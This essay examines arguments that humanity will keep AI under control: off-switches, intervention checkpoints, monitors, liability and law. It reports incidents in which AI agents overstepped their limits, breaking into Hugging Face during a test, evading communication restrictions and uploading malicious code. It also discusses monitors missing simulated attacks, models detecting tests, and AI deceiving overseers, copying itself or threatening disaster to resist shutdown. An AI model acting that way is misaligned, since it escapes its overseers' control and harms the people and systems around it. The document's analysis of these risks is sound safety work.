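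Governments acted on that warning before the damage became a disaster, but luck helped too. Paul Crutzen, who shared the 1995 Nobel Prize in chemistry with Molina and Rowland, said in his Nobel lecture that industry might just as well have used bromine compounds, which destroy ozone far more efficiently. In that case, he said, ozone holes would have opened everywhere and in every season during the 1970s, probably before chemists knew enough to identify the cause.

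A treaty can also fail without anyone noticing. The Soviet Union ratified the ban on biological weapons in 1975 and went on making them. On 2 April 1979, anthrax spores escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and the Russian government did not admit the truth until 1992. The cover-up kept other countries from learning from the accident for years.

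These four cases are hand-picked, and none of them destroyed a civilisation. A fair list would also include aviation and anaesthesia, which were once very dangerous and are now remarkably safe. The record suggests that people usually bring a dangerous technology under control, but often only after it has hurt many of them, and sometimes with a lot of luck. Because luck can play a part, avoiding catastrophe so far doesn't prove that the risks were managed well.

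In *The Destabilising Effect of Technology*, Gabe and Shimi (2026) argue that destructive uses of an invention are easier to find than constructive ones, so each new technology brings a period of shock until laws and customs catch up. They think society has lost its ability to absorb these shocks, and cite social media and junk food as examples. Their claim about destructive uses is plausible, but the history of leaded petrol suggests that society was never very good at absorbing shocks.

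### What is different about AI

Speed is the most obvious difference. Governments took 13 years to get from the first warning about CFCs to a treaty, whereas the leading AI models took eight months to get good at the ARC-AGI-3 puzzles. Narayanan and Kapoor would answer that high test scores don't mean organisations have adopted the technology. But they concede in their later Knight First Amendment Institute essay that an attacker doesn't have to wait for organisations to adopt it, so their argument about misuse depends on whether AI helps attackers or defenders more.

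The companies that build AI don't have to wait either. The *Guide* says that risks arise "when AI is deployed, not when it is developed", which is meant to give people many chances to intervene. The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face contradicts this, since most of the agents involved ran on a model that OpenAI had not released. The attack was one of several such incidents. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta all reached real-world systems during security tests over the summer. *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2026) mentions OpenAI agents that used an old wiki to communicate despite restrictions, and others that attacked a software repository and tried to upload malicious code. Kapoor and Narayanan take the incidents seriously, and describe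 their position as a middle ground between the cybersecurity and AI safety communities.

AI is also easy to copy. The treaties on nuclear weapons worked as well as they did partly because a bomb needs enriched uranium, which is hard to get. AI has no equivalent, as Kapoor and Narayanan point out when they argue that nonproliferation will fail. They are probably right, but this also makes nuclear weapons a poor example of how people will manage AI. Every copy of a popular model shares its flaws, much as the many computers running Windows in the 2000s shared flaws that let worms spread. A company can repair all the copies it runs at once, but not those that other people have downloaded.

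Most earlier technologies did nothing unless someone used them. Leaded petrol, for example, could not act to get around a ban. Germs are the closest to AI in this respect because they spread without help, which is why laboratory escapes are so worrying. An AI agent can also switch methods when one fails, as the agents in the Hugging Face attack did for days.

The most important difference is whether people can survive the first serious failure and learn from it. Engineers and regulators made steamboats safe by investigating boiler explosions and improving other boats. Learning from failure and building resilience can help a society recover from large accidents, but neither works after extinction or another disaster that leaves nobody in charge to learn from it.

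Optimists can reply that small failures will come first and give people practice. The Hugging Face attack is good evidence for this, because it was alarming and caused limited damage. Pessimists answer that a more capable system might behave well until it could no longer be stopped. Narayanan and Kapoor treat deception as an engineering problem and note that AI also helps detect it. Yet in the Asterisk essay they agreed that AI systems will continue to be misaligned, often in ways that tests don't catch. That weakens their earlier assurance that a faulty system would fail at small jobs before it got a large one. They rely instead on limiting what any system can do, for example by giving it access only to what its task requires.

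*AI is not normal technology*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, accepts much of the argument about misleading test scores and slow adoption but still predicts that AI will change what it means to be human more than any earlier invention. Adoption could be slow and the change could still be that large, because slow adoption doesn't limit what a few systems could do.

### The cyberattacks of autumn 2026

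Computer security offers the best early test of resilience, because attackers there took up AI quickly. In June 2026 the Five Eyes intelligence alliance (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) warned that AI would transform cyberattack and defence within months. By late September software makers were issuing fixes at record rates, but nobody had observed a comparable rise in attacks. On 3 November Richard Horne, head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), warned of an "unprecedented rise" in incidents, as Martin (2026) reported in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months*. At least the start of that rise had come by 24 November, when *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (NCSC, 2026) reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks that used AI.

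The details support Narayanan and Kapoor. Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* that the NCSC found that none of the weaknesses were new, and that good security practice would prevent nearly everything it had seen. The attackers used agent programs that search exhaustively, learn from their failures and cost little to run, but these gave them no ability that a typical attacker lacked. The programs were also noisy, and therefore easy to detect. We would expect these findings if AI is a stronger version of a familiar danger.

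But the NCSC's finding shows only that adequate defences exist, not that people will put them in place in time to prevent harm. One of the attack programs, Artex, was reportedly behind an intrusion at the European Commission in October. The organisations at risk have had years to fix these weaknesses, and many have not. Kapoor and Narayanan themselves expect schools, hospitals and power grids to be in real danger, and they describe the US government's record on resilience as underwhelming. They also concede that for a while after the internet arrived, 15-year-olds could bring down major websites.

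The November finding about real attacks may also date quickly. The NCSC warned that future attack programs could be stealthier, and David Chismon, a senior NCSC official, had said in September that AI would help attackers more than defenders in the short term. A week after the reassuring report, the agency published *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (NCSC, 2026). KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) explains that two AI models had solved the hardest hacking test built by the UK's AI Security Institute, which had no deliberately planted flaw. Because this was a test, the November finding still stands, but it describes what criminals were doing with cheaper or older tools. The NCSC told organisations to expose less of their equipment to the internet. In *Cyber chief* (NCSC, 2026), it predicted AI-powered attacks on Britain's critical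 infrastructure within two years and called for urgent investment in resilience.

### Evidence that would settle the matter

Some of this dispute can be tested by observation. If AI models keep improving for several years while well-defended organisations keep repelling nearly all AI-assisted attacks, the resilience view will have passed a hard test. It will be hard to defend if attackers start getting into organisations that follow good practice, using previously unknown weaknesses faster than anyone can repair them. The same comparison would be useful in biology, where testers can place dangerous orders to see whether screening catches them.

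Narayanan and Kapoor also offered a test of their view that intelligence has limited returns by predicting that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting political events. In *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, Ben Wilson reported that ten professional forecasters beat the ten best AI systems by only 0.26 points per question, a statistical tie. The gap had been 20 points in spring 2025. The prediction has held so far, but a clear and lasting AI lead would refute it.

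Narayanan and Kapoor say they would be more likely to be wrong if AI achieved recursive self-improvement, in which each system builds a better successor. Their argument also relies on caution in dangerous work, such as running power stations, so rapid adoption of AI there without long trials would count against them. The Asterisk essay says its authors were working together on measurements that could tell their two futures apart before either arrives.

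The hardest thing to establish is whether small failures will always come before large ones. A long series of minor incidents, each followed by a lasting fix, would make that more likely. So would experiments in which one group of researchers secretly trains a model to misbehave only when the stakes are high, and a second group, not told what to look for, finds the fault before the model misbehaves. If the second group keeps missing the fault, a model's clean record on small jobs will be much weaker evidence that it is safe to use on large ones.

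## The argument that people would notice and switch it off

Someone who accepts that AI could become very capable and pursue its own goals may still expect people to stop it by cutting off the electricity its computers need. Scribner (2026) reports in *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* that President Trump said we "always have something to stop them". This is an objection to step 3 of the basic case, that nobody stops the AI in time.

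### From "don't build one" to a hand on the plug

Pinker gives the shortest version of this argument in *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas*. He grants that anyone can imagine a doomsday computer that is malevolent, all-powerful, always on and tamperproof, but answers, "Don't build one." He adds that without human cooperation a power-hungry AI would remain "an impotent brain in a vat", because it would need people to build its processors, power supply and robots. He also finds it absurd to think that people clever enough to design such a machine would give it control of the universe without testing it.

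"Don't build one" is hard to fault as advice, and Yudkowsky and Soares, who expect a catastrophe, also give it. It is weaker as a prediction that nobody will build one. Several companies are trying to build superhuman AI, and none of them means it to be malevolent, so the danger would come from a machine that its builders wrongly believed to be safe. Testing should catch some of these mistakes, but the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face happened during a test.

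Eric Schmidt, then executive chairman of Google's parent company, gave the best-known version at a 2016 Stockholm conference covered by Gizmodo. If computers tried to destroy us, he asked, wouldn't people notice and start turning them off? He then described a race in which people shut computers down while the AI moved to others, until it reached the last computer and nobody could turn it off. According to Business Insider's *Eric Schmidt dismissed the AI fears raised by Stephen Hawking*, he dismissed this as "a movie" and said that no such scenario was possible given the present state of the earth.

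Schmidt identified the main difficulty with an off switch, which is that software can move, but he dismissed it because it sounded like a film. His remark about the state of the earth was a better reason, since no AI in 2016 could have evaded shutdown that way, but that reason has to be checked again as AI improves.

Schmidt predicted in 2016 that people would turn the machines off, but by 2024 he was urging them to make sure they could. In 2018 he told the Munich Security Conference that "movie-inspired death scenarios" were one to two decades away and that people should worry about them "in a while", Defense News (2018) reported. By 2023, Swoboda and colleagues note, he was calling AI an existential risk, mainly because of misuse. In December 2024 he said that once a system can improve itself, "we need to seriously think about unplugging it" (Fortune, 2024). When an interviewer asked whether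 such a system could resist, he replied that "in theory, we better have somebody with a hand on the plug", according to Quartz.

### AI's need for human labour

Writing in the magazine Noema, Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues make the most detailed case. They write that when one species has wiped out another, it has done so by competing for resources, hunting, or changing the environment. In their view, AI doesn't compete with people for resources, because people provide its resources, and it can't hunt anyone unless somebody gives it control of weapons of mass destruction. People also control its effect on the climate, since "data centers do not build themselves". They argue that an AI would need a fully automated economy to do without people, and that each major step toward one would warn people that the danger was becoming more pressing and give them a chance to step in.

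This dependence is a real obstacle to extinction, but it offers people limited protection. An AI that needs miners and engineers has a reason to keep some of them alive, but no reason to keep eight billion people alive or to leave any of them in charge. The protection also depends on the AI planning for its own upkeep. In the July break-in, some agents gave up their own survival to help others cheat, so a dangerous system might destroy things it depends on. A terrorist who used AI to design a plague wouldn't need an automated economy.

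Richards and colleagues consider whether an AI could talk people into doing its physical work. They recommend teaching people to resist manipulation and developing software to counter it, as organisations already do for phishing emails. These measures would help, but phishing still deceives people despite similar defences.

One company automates a warehouse and another automates a mine, each for sensible reasons, and nobody ever has to decide whether the whole economy should run without people. The word "checkpoint" may also mislead, because it can suggest that someone is in place to stop the process.

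### The argument written out

Swoboda and colleagues combine these remarks into what they call the Checkpoints for Intervention Argument. In slightly simplified form it runs:

1. A superintelligent AI could threaten humanity only after people had passed several checkpoints.
2. These include the decisions whether to build it, whether to give up control of the resources it needs, whether to automate the economy fully, whether to give it access to weapons of mass destruction, and the ability to shut it down if it becomes a threat.
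3. At any checkpoint, people have an opportunity to prevent or reduce the danger.
4. So people can prevent an existential catastrophe by making the right decisions at these checkpoints.

Premise 1 is plausible for a superintelligence, though it leaves out misuse of weaker systems. Premise 2 assumes that people will be able to shut the AI down, which is what the pessimists dispute. The step from 3 to 4 also has a small gap, because an opportunity to "prevent or reduce" a danger may be only an opportunity to reduce it.

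Even if a defender repaired all of that, the argument would show only that people could switch a dangerous AI off, and dismissing the risk requires knowing that they would. A driver heading for a wall can brake until the last moment, but some drivers hit it because they are asleep or looking at a phone.

To stop a dangerous system, people have to notice the danger, agree to act, and then act effectively before it is too late. Suppose that each of these has an 80% chance, given that the earlier ones have happened. The chance of stopping the system at one checkpoint is then 0.8³, or about 51%. The defender can answer that people need to succeed only once. With five independent checkpoints of this kind, the chance of failing at all of them is

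(1 − 0.8³)⁵ ≈ 2.8%

This calculation uses the same arithmetic as Hanania's and has the same weakness. If people miss one checkpoint because companies are racing, or because the AI hides what it is doing, they are likely to miss the next one for the same reason. If all five checkpoints succeed or fail together, the chance of failure is 49%. The true figure is probably between 2.8% and 49%, and even 2.8% would be too high to dismiss.

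The assumption that safeguards fail independently is especially doubtful when an AI system hides its misbehaviour. Colgan, Bradley and colleagues point out in *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (2026) that a capable system could cause several failures at once by deceiving or coercing the people who would order a shutdown. Several safeguards failing together would then be the result the system was working toward rather than an unlikely coincidence.

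### Before and after a superintelligence exists

Swoboda and colleagues separate the decision to build a superintelligence from the checkpoints after it exists, in which they have little faith. They argue that because a superintelligence would by definition outdo people at planning and persuasion, it could earn money on financial markets, sway public opinion and break into military networks. It could also keep copies of itself in many places, or threaten disaster if anyone tried to switch it off. According to The Spectator, Yudkowsky and Soares also rely on copying in their reply to people who would switch it off.

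This rebuttal infers too much from a definition. A machine could be better than people at every mental task and still fail at those that are beyond anyone. Even the best possible trader can't predict a price that moves at random. Pinker objects to treating intelligence as a "miraculous elixir" that can attain any goal. Even a superintelligence would have to wait for the results of its experiments, and copies of it would need suitable computers to run on. Swoboda and colleagues list things a superintelligence could do and conclude that it would probably succeed, without estimating how hard any of them would be. Sceptics make a similar leap when they argue that people could intervene and conclude that they would.

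But the later checkpoints can fail even if the system isn't exceptionally intelligent. Colgan and colleagues consider a moderately dangerous system running on computers that people can identify. They conclude that neither federal nor state officials in the US could quickly and lawfully stop it by cutting its electricity. Officials might not know which building it was in. Data centres have backup power, which kept them running in two recent events when they lost their grid connection. The law is also unclear, and if the companies involved refused to act, the most realistic route would be through the courts, which takes time.

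Cutting the power is the last of six responses in their analysis, after gentler ones such as monitoring the system, cancelling its passwords and having its developer shut it down. They expect that officials might quickly disregard the legal obstacles in an emergency that threatened civilisation. That makes the finding less alarming, though officials would first have to recognise the emergency. The study also covers only the United States. Cutting the power probably wouldn't work if a system could set itself up elsewhere faster than people could find it.

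### Emergency brakes

Companies have started to build better ways to stop their AI systems. After the July break-in, Scribner reports, OpenAI introduced a procedure in which one AI monitors the written reasoning of others and alerts staff when an agent seems to be doing something dangerous. The staff must pause the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face. The company already knew what to look for when it made that judgement, but a day would have been plenty of time to stop the agents.

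Pausing by default is sensible because work stops when there is doubt, but it is practical only if there are few false alarms. Suppose a company runs ten million tasks a day and its monitor wrongly flags one in 100,000. Staff would get 100 false alarms a day, or one about every 14 minutes, and might start clearing them without looking closely. OpenAI says it aims to make shutdown fully automatic in severe cases. Staff could then no longer dismiss a real alarm in those cases, but shutdown would depend entirely on the monitor detecting the problem.

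Monitors still miss a lot. Anthropic tested one against 40 simulated attacks, running each ten times. The monitor missed 20 of them in all ten runs and caught only eight every time. An AI that picked five of the 40 attacks at random would have only about a 2% chance of picking five that the monitor always missed, but an AI that knew which ones those were could evade it every time. Researchers designed the attacks for the test, so the results don't show how much ordinary misbehaviour gets through.

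Other ways to stop an agent cut off something it needs, such as credentials or chips. The software company MuleSoft sells an "Agent Kill Switch" that blocks the agent's credentials, and says it works even if the agent tries to evade it. In 2024 the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, proposed AI chips that would stop working without a valid licence. This would partly answer Schmidt's worry about an AI that moves from computer to computer, since the AI couldn't run on unlicensed chips. But every country with access to such chips would have to cooperate, and the locks would need to withstand expert attackers.

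### A government withdraws two models

In June 2026 a government tried something close to an off switch. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company released Claude Fable 5 for general use on 9 June, along with Claude Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards for a small group of trusted partners. Researchers at Amazon then got around some of Fable's safeguards and had it identify software flaws and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one.

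At 5:21 p.m. on 12 June, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off access to Fable 5 and Mythos for all foreign nationals, including its own employees. Anthropic explained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it had to disable both models for every customer to comply. It did so within hours, according to Rozenshtein's *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026). The government allowed more than 100 American companies and agencies to use Mythos again on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Fable returned the next day.

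This is good evidence for the sceptics, because it shows that a government can stop a leading AI company without the company's agreement. Rozenshtein reports that, by the government's account, Anthropic had already refused a request to fix the weakness or withdraw the model. In the same period, according to DW, the government asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners.

It was also an easy case. The models did not resist and ran on computers that Anthropic and its partners controlled. They had been out for three days, so few customers could have come to depend on them, and Anthropic's older models stayed available. The order cut off users but did not delete anything. It also came after the release, so it isn't evidence that officials would stop a company from building a dangerous model.

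The two sides also disagreed about the danger. David Sacks, defending the order, said the bypass made a cyber weapon operable. Anthropic replied that several weaker models could find the same flaws. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* called the decision "entirely arbitrary" because it rested on no formal tests or agreed thresholds. A Commerce Department official later told Congress that other agencies had not reviewed the order and did not need to (S&P Global (2026)). Skipping that review may have sped up the order, but officials who can act without agreed standards can also stop a harmless model or leave a dangerous one alone. Anthropic itself said the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a fair process set out in law.

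Switching off an AI model has commercial costs, which give both companies and governments a reason to hesitate before doing it again. A technology industry source quoted in Axios' *Trump's AI export strategy runs into Trump's export controls* (2026) said that foreign customers would hesitate to buy American AI if they thought Washington could disable it. Bove (2026) noted in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that the threat of another shutdown could hinder Anthropic's planned sale of shares to the public.

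### The pause that no laboratory joined

The evidence on voluntary restraint is less encouraging. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking AI developers to stop work on the most powerful systems for six months. Elon Musk and Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak signed it. According to Swoboda and colleagues, no leading laboratory paused, and the companies went on to build more powerful models.

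Schmidt opposed the pause because he thought it would "simply benefit China", even though he also thought that "things could be worse than people are saying" (Prakash, 2023, *Former Google CEO Eric Schmidt doesn't support a 6-month A.I. pause*). Seven years earlier he had expected people to turn the computers off, but his concern about China now gave him a reason to leave them on.

Swoboda and colleagues argue that if companies couldn't agree to pause when relatively little money was at stake, we have no good reason to expect restraint when the stakes are highest. This conclusion is hasty, because many people in 2023 did not believe that the next models would be dangerous, and the models built during those six months did not cause a catastrophe. Companies might act differently if they could see the danger. The episode does show that a public warning isn't enough by itself to make companies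 pause, even when famous people sign it.

Since then, some leaders of AI companies have come to share the worry, but they have not stopped development. Anthropic's chief executive called for slower development in September 2026, and the company released a more capable model in November. A company that slows down alone may fall behind. Governments have the same problem. Hale (2026) reports in *You're still going to be steamrolled by the super intelligences* that the British government rejected calls for a kill switch in September 2026. As the quotation in that title suggests, a switch in London would not affect machines in the United States.

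### Agreeing on the danger and paying to stop

Much of the disagreement is about whether people would recognise the warning signs and agree on what they mean. Optimists can point to July 2026, when Hugging Face locked the agents out within days and nobody seriously denied that something had gone wrong. Pessimists expect the signs to be less clear in more capable systems. Swoboda and colleagues note that new abilities have surprised developers before, and that tools for explaining a model's inner workings can give plausible but wrong answers. Tests help only if a model behaves the same way when nobody is testing it. OpenAI reported in November 2026 that its newest model showed more signs of detecting when it was being tested.

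Agreement is harder still if each warning has an innocent explanation. Anthropic said after the June order that governments have not agreed on how serious a way around a model's safeguards must be to justify action. That question is fairly simple, because engineers can repeat the method and see what the model produces. It is much harder to settle whether a model secretly has bad aims. Hall reported in *What even is an AI kill switch?* that experts were still discussing what an emergency stop would involve and who would decide to use it.

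The other main disagreement is about cost. Suppose an AI system may be about to do $10 billion of damage, and switching it off would cost $100 million. On ordinary cost-benefit reasoning, its owner should switch it off as soon as the danger seems more than 1% likely. If hospitals, banks and power companies came to rely on the system, so that switching it off cost $5 billion, the danger would have to seem more than 50% likely. An alarm that would have justified a shutdown in the first year might then be too weak to justify one in the fifth, although the system was just as dangerous. (If everyone's life were at stake, even a slight suspicion could justify an expensive shutdown, but someone would have to take it seriously.)

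People can make switching off an AI less disruptive. A hospital can practise working without its AI, as many already practise for power cuts, and customers can keep a second supplier. In June 2026, Anthropic's older models served as the backup. A backup is less useful if it has the same fault as the system it replaces, and people are less able to take over if they have forgotten how to do the work.

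Governments could find out how disruptive it has become to switch off a widely used model by holding drills in which a company does so without warning its customers. If the shutdown took minutes and caused only delays, Schmidt's confidence in 2016 would look more reasonable. If companies and officials refused to hold the drill because it would disrupt too many hospitals and banks, that would be a reason to doubt they would switch the model off in a real emergency.

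## The argument that companies, courts and governments will hold developers to account

People would have less need to switch off dangerous AI if developers had good enough reasons not to release it. A company whose product hurts people can lose customers, lawsuits and its licence. Many people expect the risk of such losses to make AI developers careful, and courts and regulators to correct any remaining mistakes. If they are right, AI is less likely to go wrong or be misused (step 2 of the basic case), and people are more likely to stop it in time if that happens (step 3).

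### Mueller and Hanson on law and markets

Milton Mueller, a professor of public policy at Georgia Tech, makes this argument in *Artificial General Intelligence* (2025), published in the Journal of Cyber Policy. According to a summary by Georgia Tech, he thinks that computer scientists are often poor judges of a technology's social effects, and that society decides how far AI can go. When an AI seems to disregard its instructions, he blames inconsistencies in the instructions. In a boat-racing video game that he studied, an AI scored more points by circling the course than by trying to win. Mueller calls this a glitch in the reward structure and says that "computer scientists can reprogram it to fix the problem". He compares the AI's behavior to that of clever people in any regulated industry who find ways to follow the rules and still do bad things.

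Mueller also points out that different laws and institutions already govern AI's many uses. Copyright law applies to the data that developers collect, for example, and the Food and Drug Administration can oversee AI in medicine. He therefore prefers rules for each sector to rules for AI in general.

This is good advice about most of the harm AI does, because a drug regulator knows more about dosing errors than a new AI agency would. It is less useful for catastrophes, which may not belong to any sector. The OpenAI agents' attack on Hugging Face in July 2026, for example, involved neither medicine nor copyright. The boat is also an easy case, since anyone could see it going in circles and nobody got hurt. Developers have to retrain a language model to fix its behaviour, because they can't just rewrite a line of code, and Kutasov and colleagues found that even thousands of examples of good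 behaviour may not help much.

The economist Robin Hanson makes a broader argument in *What Are Reasonable AI Fears?* (Quillette, 2023). He predicts "lawful capitalism", in which many organisations supply many AIs, and law and competition push them to make their systems behave. They test their AIs closely because testing is cheap, and because faulty ones embarrass them and cause damage they have to pay for. Hanson expects the worst failures to resemble military coups or managers stealing from a firm's owners, which are bad but usually don't threaten the rest of the world.

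He makes an exception for failures that might hurt outsiders more than the organisations responsible. For those, he would extend liability law, which makes people pay for harm they cause, and perhaps require insurance. Any AI catastrophe would fall under this exception, because it would mostly hurt outsiders.

The argument that people draw from views like these has the following form:

1. Developers whose AI does serious harm will lose money, customers or permission to operate.
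2. So developers have a strong reason to prevent serious harm.
3. If developers have a strong reason to prevent a harm, they will prevent it, or courts and regulators will make them correct the fault in time.
4. An AI catastrophe would be a serious harm.
5. So developers, courts and regulators will prevent an AI catastrophe.

The conclusion follows from the premises, but premise 3 is mistaken, because having a reason to do something doesn't make someone able to do it. Surgeons have every reason to keep their patients alive, and some patients still die. Premise 1 is true of nearly all the harm that companies do, but not of the largest harms.

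### What deterrence requires

The threat of punishment makes a company more careful only if the harm can be discovered and traced to the company, and the company has enough to lose. The victims and the courts must also survive in good enough shape to impose the penalty.

Economists have studied some of these conditions for decades. Shavell (1984), in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, compared lawsuits with safety rules as ways to control accidents. The choice depends partly on who knows more about the risk, administrative costs, whether the people responsible could pay in full, and whether they would be sued at all. Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan, in *Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures*, call the inability to pay in full the "judgment proof" problem and the chance of avoiding a lawsuit the "disappearing defendant" problem.

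The table applies the conditions to two events from 2026, including one in which driverless cars drove into roadworks, and to two imagined catastrophes.

| Condition | Waymo's cars on the freeway | The attack on Hugging Face | A plague made with AI's help | A permanent loss of human control |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Somebody detects the harm | Yes | Yes, within days | Yes, but perhaps weeks late | Perhaps only when it is too late |
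| Somebody can trace it to a developer | Yes | Yes | Doubtful, especially if the culprits downloaded the model | Probably |
| The developer has enough to lose | Yes | Yes | No, the damage would far exceed its assets | No |
| Courts and victims can still act | Yes | Yes | Probably | No |

A company can't pay more than it has, and its shareholders can usually lose only what they invested. On AXRP, a podcast about AI safety research, the law professor Gabriel Weil gives the example of an AI that kills a million people (*Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*, 2024). The damages would bankrupt its developer, no plausible insurance policy would cover them, and the victims would never recover most of the money.

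This limit also affects how much a company will spend on safety beforehand. Let *H* be the harm a disaster would do, *A* the company's assets, and *q* the chance that victims could win a lawsuit. If a precaution lowers the chance of the disaster by *d*, then

benefit of the precaution to society = *d* × *H*

benefit of the precaution to the company = *d* × *q* × (*H* or *A*, whichever is smaller)

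If a disaster kills a million people and each death counts as a loss of $10 million, *H* is $10 trillion. Reducing the chance of this disaster from 1% to 0.5% would be worth $50 billion to society. But it would save a company with $100 billion in assets only $500 million in expected damages, even if the victims were certain to win in court. A company that cared only about money would therefore refuse to spend $1 billion on the precaution. If nobody would be left to sue, *q* is zero, and the threat of a lawsuit gives the company no reason to spend anything.

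The threat of punishment after a harm can help prevent it. Laws against murder, for example, prevent some murders because people expect to be punished. But this does not work for a catastrophe that would destroy the courts, because nobody could expect them to punish anyone afterwards.

A sceptic can fairly reply that the people who run AI companies would die in an extinction too, and so would their children, which should frighten them more than any lawsuit. This fear probably does make them more careful, but it works only on people who believe in the danger, and competition can weaken it even then. A chief executive might think that the company's next model has a 2% chance of causing a catastrophe, and that a rival will release an equally dangerous model within months whatever the company does. In that case, holding back would lose the company its lead and hardly reduce the danger. Bengio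 adds that uncertainty makes it easy for developers to convince themselves that they will solve the safety problem well enough.

### Profit and thalidomide

Bengio also argues that companies have often harmed the public because it was profitable, citing fossil fuels and the drug thalidomide. The West German company Grünenthal began selling thalidomide as a sedative in 1957, and many pregnant women took it for morning sickness. More than 10,000 babies worldwide had severe birth defects as a result. Grünenthal withdrew the drug in November 1961, after doctors linked it to the defects. A criminal trial of its managers ended in 1970 without a verdict, after the company agreed to pay compensation.

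Bengio describes thalidomide as something drug companies did before the FDA, but the FDA already existed. One of its reviewers, Frances Kelsey, kept asking for better evidence that the drug was safe and never approved it, so it harmed only a small number of American babies. Both countries had courts that could award damages, but the United States also had an official who could block the drug before it went on sale. Thalidomide is evidence that companies can't always restrain themselves, but it is also one of the best examples of a government preventing a disaster.

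A drug regulator can ask for trials on a few thousand patients, which will reveal most of the serious side effects. Nobody yet has a test that would reliably reveal a hidden danger in advanced AI, so even an official with Kelsey's powers and stubbornness might approve a dangerous model.

### Whether the law can restrain an AI

All the penalties so far fall on the developer. Hanson observes that the law already holds people strictly liable for pet tigers, which means that owners have to pay for any harm the tiger does, however careful they were. The rule gives owners a reason to build stronger cages, or not to keep tigers, but it has no effect on the tiger. A large fine can likewise make a company put more effort into training and monitoring its AI, but the AI won't behave any better unless those methods work, and a larger fine won't help a company that doesn't know how to find the fault.

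An AI that understood the law might take it into account, but it could understand a law without respecting its purpose. Bengio expects an AI smarter than the best legal team to find loopholes in the law as well as in its own instructions. Governments respond to loopholes by amending the law, and they can keep doing so because no single loophole has ended in disaster. Bengio doubts people would get many attempts against a superintelligence.

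Hanson thinks that law could restrain AIs themselves, even very powerful ones. In *Prefer law to values*, he argues that people choosing a foreign country to retire in would ask whether its residents obey the law and respect property, rather than study surveys of their values. He sees people living among much more capable machines as being in the same position. They could live comfortably off their savings as long as the machines used the same law among themselves as they used with people. In *Let's Not Kill All The Lawyers*, Hanson notes that everyone else could rob today's retirees but doesn't.

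According to Hanson, economists attribute this restraint mainly to fear of punishment and disapproval rather than to kindness. A group that seizes another group's property also has to worry that it might be the next victim. These fears would give AIs a reason to leave human property alone even if they cared nothing for people.

The comparison with retirees is weaker than it looks, because retirees vote and many have children who would defend them. Nearly every worker also expects to be old one day, so workers who protect pensions are protecting their own future. AIs would have no human parents to worry about and would not expect to become human. *Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, from If Anyone Builds It, compares humans to animals instead. Human societies have elaborate property law, but it protects animals only where people happen to value them. AIs could similarly respect each other's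 property and ignore ours.

A forum post, *Might law save us from uncaring AI*, considers when a powerful AI would gain from theft. At first glance, it would take someone's property if what it could make with the property, minus the cost of stealing it, was worth more than what the person would make with it. That condition would be easier to meet as AI became more productive, so the author had expected the law to protect people only while AI was about as weak as they were, but later became somewhat more hopeful. Hanson's point about later seizures suggests one reason for hope. If stealing from humans would make AIs distrust one another's promises, the cost of stealing could rise too. That would depend on whether AIs could agree to treat humans as a special case, and people have often excluded one group from the law while keeping it for themselves.

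A commenter on Hanson's post raised the more basic objection that if engineers can build an AI that values obeying the law, they can presumably give it other good values too. Hanson's approach therefore doesn't avoid the problem of controlling an AI's values, at least until there are enough AIs to police each other.

Other scholars propose changing the law so that AIs would have something to lose. In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein argue that today's law puts humans and AIs in a prisoner's dilemma, where each side does better by attacking, no matter what the other does, even though both would be better off at peace. They would let AIs make contracts, own property and sue for harm, as corporations can. Humans and AIs could then make many small trades, and an AI that attacked people would lose the profits from future trade. In a commentary for LawAI, they say that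 AI systems will increasingly be able to cause catastrophes without a human intermediary, so the law needs ways to govern them directly.

Trade would give a moderately powerful AI a reason to keep the peace. But Bengio, replying to people who expect AI to be kind, writes that deals hold only when neither side can be confident of defeating the other. A stronger AI that was sure of winning could take everything at once and wouldn't need the profits from trade. Property rights would also let AIs build up wealth legally, which could hasten a different kind of loss of control.

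### California, Waymo and OpenAI

A case from autumn 2026 shows how well accountability works when its conditions hold. On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways. Three of the cars had driven into a construction closure on Highway 101, according to *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026). On Highway 280, a driver filmed another Waymo car trying to pass highway patrol officers who were holding back traffic. Waymo said the incidents near the construction site caused no injuries or collisions. The order covered only California, but the company stopped its freeway rides in every market, according to *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter).

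This case clearly supports the sceptics' argument. Officials acted before anyone got hurt, and the company did more than they required. It was the second time in 2026 that Waymo had halted freeway rides in California, and the department found that the company's corrections had not kept its cars out of construction zones. When that first fix failed, the state could try again. Officials could also easily enforce their decision because Waymo needs a permit to carry passengers, whereas a company doesn't need a similar permit from California to train a model or use one internally.

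Five days later, California sued OpenAI over the July attack. *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports the state's claim that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. If California wins, other developers will have a strong reason to isolate their tests properly. The state has plenty of evidence, because the agents' messages record much of what they did. A more capable system might leave less. The lawsuit came four months after the attack, which is a normal delay for a court case and does no harm when the damage has already stopped.

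### Laws in three states

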